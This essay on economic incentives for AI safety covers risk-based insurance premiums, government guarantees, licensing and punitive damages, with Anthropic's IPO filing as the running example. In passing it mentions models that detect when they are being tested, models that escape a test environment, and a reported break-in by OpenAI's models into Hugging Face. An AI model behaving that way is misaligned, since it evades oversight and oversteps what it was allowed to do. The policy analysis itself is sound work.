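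Anthropic could now pay $20 billion several times over. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by thezvi about the company's registration statement, reports that it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Its share offering in November raised about $79 billion, and a private placement raised another $26 billion. Together these come to about $237 billion, not counting what Anthropic has earned or spent since June.

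But $20 billion is only 4% of the $500 billion catastrophe. The table applies the earlier risk curve to a developer with $237 billion, assuming that courts hold it liable and that its owners lose nothing beyond that money.

| Harm from the catastrophe | Safety spending with no guarantee | Safety spending with a full risk-based premium |
|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $69m | $69m |
| $500bn | $317m | $391m |
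| $5tn | $317m | $621m |

The premium doesn't change safety spending when the possible loss is $20 billion, because the developer would pay for all of it anyway. For a $500 billion loss, the premium adds $74 million of safety spending, much less than the $230 million it added for the developer with $50 billion. For a $5 trillion loss, it almost doubles safety spending.

Anthropic's market value is much larger, at about $2 trillion when trading opened (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), but victims couldn't collect that much because the share price would fall after a catastrophe. Even without a disaster, the shares fell from $111.50 at the opening to just over $97 at the close that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), a loss of about $250 billion in value. The company could try to sell new shares to pay damages, but investors would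 hesitate if their money went straight to victims.

Victims might also have to share the $237 billion with suppliers. According to thezvi, Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements that last seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of them. If the company failed and its suppliers claimed the full sum, ranking equally with the victims of a $500 billion catastrophe, the victims would collect about $125 billion. They would probably get more in practice, because the suppliers could reduce their losses by renting the computers to somebody else.

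Market value is a better guide to deterrence than to compensation. If a catastrophe destroyed Anthropic, its owners would lose roughly $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price, more than three times the harm. The seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). On the same risk curve, a developer with $1.75 trillion at stake would spend $516 million on safety without any premium, more than the $391 million that would be best for society.

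A price may add little to safety spending at the richest developers if their owners expect a catastrophe to ruin the company. If the owners expect a rescue, or a guarantee that keeps the company in business, they stand to lose much less, so there is more reason to charge a price.

### When courts might not hold the developer liable

A private insurer charges for the damages it expects courts to award, so its premium is too low if victims are likely to lose their cases. A government guarantee can avoid this problem by paying victims regardless of fault and charging the developer for the expected harm.

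Suppose victims have only a 20% chance of winning in court against the developer with $50 billion. Under the guarantee in the last row, the developer owes the $50 billion retention only if it loses.

| Arrangement | Stake | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $10bn | $0 |
| Liability insurance with a full risk-based premium | $100bn | $230m |
| Guarantee that pays regardless of fault, with a full risk-based premium | $460bn | $383m |

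Nobody knows the odds of a catastrophic AI loss. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The case may not settle who would have to pay after a catastrophe.

Trout prefers no-fault liability for AI catastrophes, so that insurers work on reducing harm instead of contesting blame. He cites workers' compensation as a precedent. In the 1910s, American laws made employers responsible for workplace injuries, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout gives much of the credit to insurers' inspectors and safety engineers, but factories were also modernising in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to insurers.

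### Developers that stay out

A voluntary scheme with a steep premium would struggle to attract developers, because joining would cost them more than it saved. If four of the five developers joined anyway, the combined yearly risk from all five would be 0.28%, compared with 0.1% if everyone joined. The one outside the scheme would account for more than two-thirds of that 0.28%. It would also save $230 million a year, which it could use to undercut the others.

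A law that only requires developers to have insurance may not be enough either. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through subsidiaries, according to Trout. A developer that pays its premium to its own subsidiary gets no new reason to be careful, because the money stays within the same corporate group. Smaller competitors can't do this easily and would have to pay whatever outside insurers charged.

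Governments can enforce participation by making it a condition of something developers need. In October 2026, an opinion article on the progressive news site Common Dreams urged Congress to require a federal licence for any public share offering by a frontier developer. The licence would require insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms. Anthropic listed its shares a few weeks later, before Congress had acted. A licence to train or release large models would give the government more lasting influence, because developers keep training new models every year after their first share sale.

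An American law would still not cover a model that a foreign company trained abroad and released for anyone to download. A high premium in the United States might even lead some customers to switch to such models.

### The gain from being first

In the example, cutting safety spending from $391 million to $161 million raises the full risk-based premium from $90 million to $900 million a year. This $810 million increase is small compared with a leading developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $1.3 billion a week, so the yearly increase equals between four and five days of its revenue.

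A developer that delays a release still keeps some revenue, though, because its existing models keep selling and some customers buy the new one later. The table shows how long a delay would have to be to cost Anthropic $810 million.

| Share of revenue lost during the delay | Cost per week | Delay that costs $810m |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $64m | nearly 13 weeks |
| 10% | $128m | about 6 weeks |
| 50% | $640m | about 9 days |

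If a delay costs 5% or 10% of revenue, a premium of this size could pay for several weeks of extra testing. But a developer that delays may also lose customers for good. Anthropic warned investors that many of its largest clients had no long-term contracts, and two customers supplied almost a quarter of its revenue in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, 2026). It also told them that it needs frequent, overlapping releases to stay competitive (The Indian Express, *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*). If investors thought that one late release would reduce Anthropic's long-term value by 1%, its owners would lose about $17 billion, more than 20 times the yearly difference in premium.

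An accurate premium doesn't correct this problem, because it charges a developer for expected harm but not for the business it takes from rivals. Suppose that skipping a month of tests raises a developer's yearly risk of a catastrophe from 0.02% to 0.05%. That adds $150 million to its premium and its own expected losses combined. Releasing the model a month early earns it $500 million, including $400 million from customers it takes from other developers. The developer comes out $350 million ahead, so it skips the tests. Society gains only $100 million from the early release and bears $150 million of extra expected harm, a net loss of $50 million.

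Trout makes the same point without numbers. He argues that if insurers could influence developers only through fair premiums, insurance would not reduce the pressure to be first. He expects insurers' safety standards and research to help more, since an insurer that covers several rivals doesn't care which of them wins. A rule that every developer must test for a month also prevents any of them from gaining a lead by skipping the tests.

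It's hard to tell how much weight developers give to being first. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. After the company's shares began trading, Dario Amodei pledged that it would take as long as necessary to make its models safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Yet in September, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, soon after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but won't slow down unless its rivals do.

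Pausing is also expensive because developers must keep paying for computers under long-term contracts even when they delay a model. Anthropic reportedly cannot cancel about 80% of its computing commitments, and Common Dreams argues that these contracts discourage any pause, even one that the company's own safety researchers recommend.

Safety work also uses scarce computing power, so it can cost a developer more than the money spent on it. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used 6% of its AI research and development computing power for safety, according to The Indian Express. If each dollar of computing used for safety could have earned two dollars elsewhere, the developer with a full risk-based premium would spend $322 million on safety instead of $391 million.

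### Harm that criminals choose to do

Some of the worst AI disasters would be deliberate. Anthropic told investors that people could use AI to design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also said it has guardrails and restricted-access programmes to stop them. A premium can give the developer a reason to improve those guardrails, even though it can't deter the criminal.

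Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a capable group tries to use the developer's model for a $500 billion attack. If the developer improves its safeguards so that they fail one time in 50 instead of one time in five, the yearly risk of a successful attack falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, and the premium falls from $900 million to $90 million. This gives the developer a strong reason to improve its safeguards, even though it can't control how often criminals try.

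However, the group might move to a rival's model. If that model's safeguards fail one time in five, the public still faces a 0.2% risk, and the guarantor has given the first developer an $810 million discount for driving the criminals to a competitor. Charging every developer the same way would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help with a dangerous model that anyone can download, because no company controls how people use it after its release.

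Private insurers have less reason than a government to price the risk of attacks by hostile states. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. An insurer that doesn't cover state-backed attacks has no financial reason to press the developer to guard against them. A guarantee would have to cover such attacks explicitly, or at least charge for the risk.

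A developer can also find it hard to reduce accidents if it doesn't know what prevents them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, and that its tests have a "significant limitation" because a model may detect a test. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warns that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to find. If nobody knows how to make such a model safer, a higher premium would mainly discourage developers from building it, though it might also encourage them to pay for research.

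### Where a safety rule already applies

If the law already required every developer to spend $391 million on the right precautions, and an agency enforced it, a risk-based premium would not make developers any more careful. If the law required only $250 million, the premium would still lead each developer to spend another $141 million.

The United States has no rule close to that for frontier AI. It has no licensing, no compulsory independent testing before release and no agency with clear authority to halt a dangerous project, according to Common Dreams. The commitment that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. California requires major developers to tell the state what safeguards they have, as Trout notes, but this does not oblige them to adopt good ones. For now, then, a premium could change developers' behaviour.

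One advantage of a price over a uniform rule is that each developer can choose a level of care that suits its own costs. Suppose a second developer has to spend twice as much as the first for the same reduction in risk. The best outcome is then a yearly risk of 0.04% for the second developer and 0.02% for the first. A rule that limited both to 0.02% would make the second spend another $138 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm. Trout cites the economist Daniel Spulber for the general result.

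Private insurers may not reward developers for exceeding the standard of care that courts apply. Trout points out that under a negligence rule, an insurer saves little when a customer goes well beyond that standard, so it has no reason to offer a discount. A government guarantor that paid victims regardless of fault would save money from the extra care and could pass some of it on to the developer.

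### What customers already pay for

An extra charge may also be unnecessary when a risk already costs the developer money in the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents the most detailed recent model of these incentives. In the model, one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot might damage an agency's reputation by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

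The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then bargains with each business over the fee, the businesses make their own safety investments, and finally they compete for customers. The cost of each unit a business sells is

c = a + b ÷ [k + (n + 1)^ρ]^β.

Here n and k are the amounts of safety-training data that the provider and the business collect. a is what the cost would be with perfect training, and b measures how expensive errors are. The exponent β measures how quickly more data reduces errors, and ρ adjusts for the provider's data being less relevant to the business's work.

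Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because fewer errors help each one win customers from the others. The provider may invest too little because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit from a safer AI model. A binding minimum standard raises safety investment in the AI model, but a strict one also cuts profits, which could slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier economic model by other researchers, a weak standard could reduce safety investment, but Tsoy does not find that effect.

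These results don't extend to a $500 billion catastrophe, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. In the model, accidents are frequent enough to follow a smooth curve, and the businesses that use the AI bear the costs. A catastrophe would be rare and could mostly harm outsiders.

Consistent with this, Trout argues that developers already work hard to stop AI from making false statements, because the company that solved the problem would gain a large commercial advantage. Preventing a rare disaster brings no such advantage. A guarantor could therefore leave small errors to the market and base its premium mainly on the risk of catastrophe.

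### Other tools for making developers careful

A guarantor that can't rely on a price has several alternatives. They suit different problems.

| Tool | When it does better than a price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher retention | The guarantor can't measure risk, and the developer is rich | Has no effect beyond what the developer can pay |
| Conditions of cover | A precaution is clearly worthwhile but hard to price | Developers may do only what the conditions require |
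| Inspection | Care can lapse quickly between premium payments | Needs expert inspectors with access to secrets |
| Refusal of cover | A developer is too dangerous to insure at any price | Works only if developers can't operate without cover |
| Licensing | Being first is worth far more than any likely premium | A mistaken regulator can block a safe model or approve a dangerous one |

A high retention now looks more useful than it did when leading developers had less money. Anthropic could pay a retention of $100 billion. On the example's risk curve, a retention of that size would lead a developer to spend $230 million on safety, even if the premium were flat.

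Private insurers often enforce their conditions by refusing to pay a customer who broke them, for example through gross negligence. A guarantor that has promised to compensate victims can't do this without making the victims suffer for the developer's breach. It could pay the victims and then claim the money back from the developer, but a bankrupt developer would have little to return.

An industry mutual would also find it hard to refuse cover to a reckless member. Federal law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from its rules against boycotts, so Trout says a mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude an AI company. It would need published standards, and probably a regulator's support, to exclude one.

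Insurers can also pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone. If a $100 million project would reduce the expected covered loss at each of five developers by $30 million, an insurer that covered all five would save $150 million. Trout cites car insurers, who jointly paid for research into crash safety and better headlights, but he admits that such cooperation between insurers is unusual.

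### Whether insurance would crowd out regulation

A government that set up a guarantee might decide that it had dealt with AI risk and no longer needed safety laws. Developers could encourage this view by arguing that their insurers already inspect them. Some of Trout's own language supports this worry, since he writes that the challenge of regulating frontier AI "can be largely outsourced to the market".

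Trout is more cautious in his proposal for a compulsory government guarantee, which he doesn't want to replace regulation completely. He hopes the guarantee will produce good risk models and safer designs, which would make sensible rules easier to write. He would also give the programme an expiry date, so that Congress would have to reconsider it. Insurers sometimes want stricter laws because these reduce their claims. American car insurers, for example, lobbied for compulsory airbags.

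Trout also points to nuclear power, where insurers' inspections and safety ratings supplement the work of public regulators. This is good evidence that insurance and regulation can coexist, but weaker evidence that insurance leads to regulation, because regulation came first. Congress allowed private nuclear plants only under federal licence from 1954, three years before it created the nuclear guarantee, whereas AI would get its guarantee before regulation. Congress could reduce the danger by putting the guarantee and a licensing law in the same bill.

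### Losses that nobody could compensate

Some disasters would be too large for any government to cover. Trout cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A guarantee would need an upper limit well below that, perhaps $1 trillion, but the guarantor should also charge for harm above the limit, even though it hasn't promised to pay for it. Otherwise, a developer would save nothing on its premium by adopting a precaution that reduced a $16 trillion disaster to a $1 trillion one.

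In the extreme case of human extinction, nobody would be left to make or receive a payment, so it makes no difference whether taxpayers or the industry had promised the money. The premium becomes a tax on risk, and its effect on developers depends on how much it falls when they make extinction less likely. Trout accepts this, noting that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too.

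Such a tax would be extremely sensitive to estimates that nobody can check. If the government valued each of eight billion lives at $1 million and ignored future generations, a developer with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction in a given year would owe $8 billion. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would owe $800 billion, about 12 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate.

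Trout quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades. Even the lower figure is equivalent to about 0.35% a year, which would mean a tax of $28 trillion a year on the industry. No company could pay its share, so the tax would amount to a ban. A government that believed Hinton's figure would do better to require licences and refuse to grant them than to set a tax.

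*Common Dreams* argues for licensing on similar grounds. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards, so the article concludes that only regulation in advance can work against extinction. That conclusion is too strong, because a tax also works in advance and could reward precautions that a licence didn't require. But a price that lets a rich developer pay and go ahead is of little use to a government when the acceptable risk is close to zero.

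The people who run AI companies would also die in an extinction, so they have a personal reason to avoid one, but they may misjudge the risk. Trout suspects a winner's curse, in which the company most willing to race ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger. A tax or licence based on other people's estimates would constrain an overconfident founder more than self-interest does.

Trout adds that precautions against large but survivable disasters should also make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two share causes. If he is right, charging developers accurately for the risk of a $500 billion catastrophe would somewhat reduce the risk of extinction too.

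### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Gabriel Weil proposes another way to charge developers for uninsurable risks, by adding punitive damages after smaller accidents. As Trout describes the plan, courts and juries would estimate how strongly an accident was correlated with those risks and set the damages accordingly.

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of an accident in which a model escapes its test environment and does $10 million of damage, and that one in 500 such accidents would become a $500 billion catastrophe. The developer can pay $50 billion of that, so each escape carries an expected $900 million of harm that it could not pay for. After an ordinary escape, a court would order it to pay $910 million, which is $10 million for the damage plus $900 million in punitive damages. The punitive part would cost the developer an average of $90 million a year, the same as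 the full risk-based premium in the earlier example.

The plan is attractive because the developer can afford the damages, nobody has to run an insurance scheme, and a developer that prevents escapes pays nothing.

Apart from the constitutional question, Trout notes that the plan would require a major change across accident law. He also expects courts to make their estimates case by case, with wide variation and without much of the relevant information. Developers would learn little about what to fix from such unpredictable damages.

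The objection about estimates is serious. A jury that thought one escape in 50 would become a catastrophe would award $9 billion in punitive damages, while a jury that thought one in 5,000 would award $90 million. But a guarantor setting a premium would need to make a similar estimate, and could also get it wrong. Still, it could consult more experts than a jury, apply the same estimate to every developer and tell them the price before an accident.

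In 2024, Trout objected that suitable accidents may be hard to find. The objection is weaker now, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that break-in is a plausible example of a small accident that resembles a much larger one. Nobody yet knows how often such a break-in would lead to a catastrophe, and some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident first. Weil's damages would do nothing to prevent those, but a guarantor that had thought of them could still charge for them in its premium.
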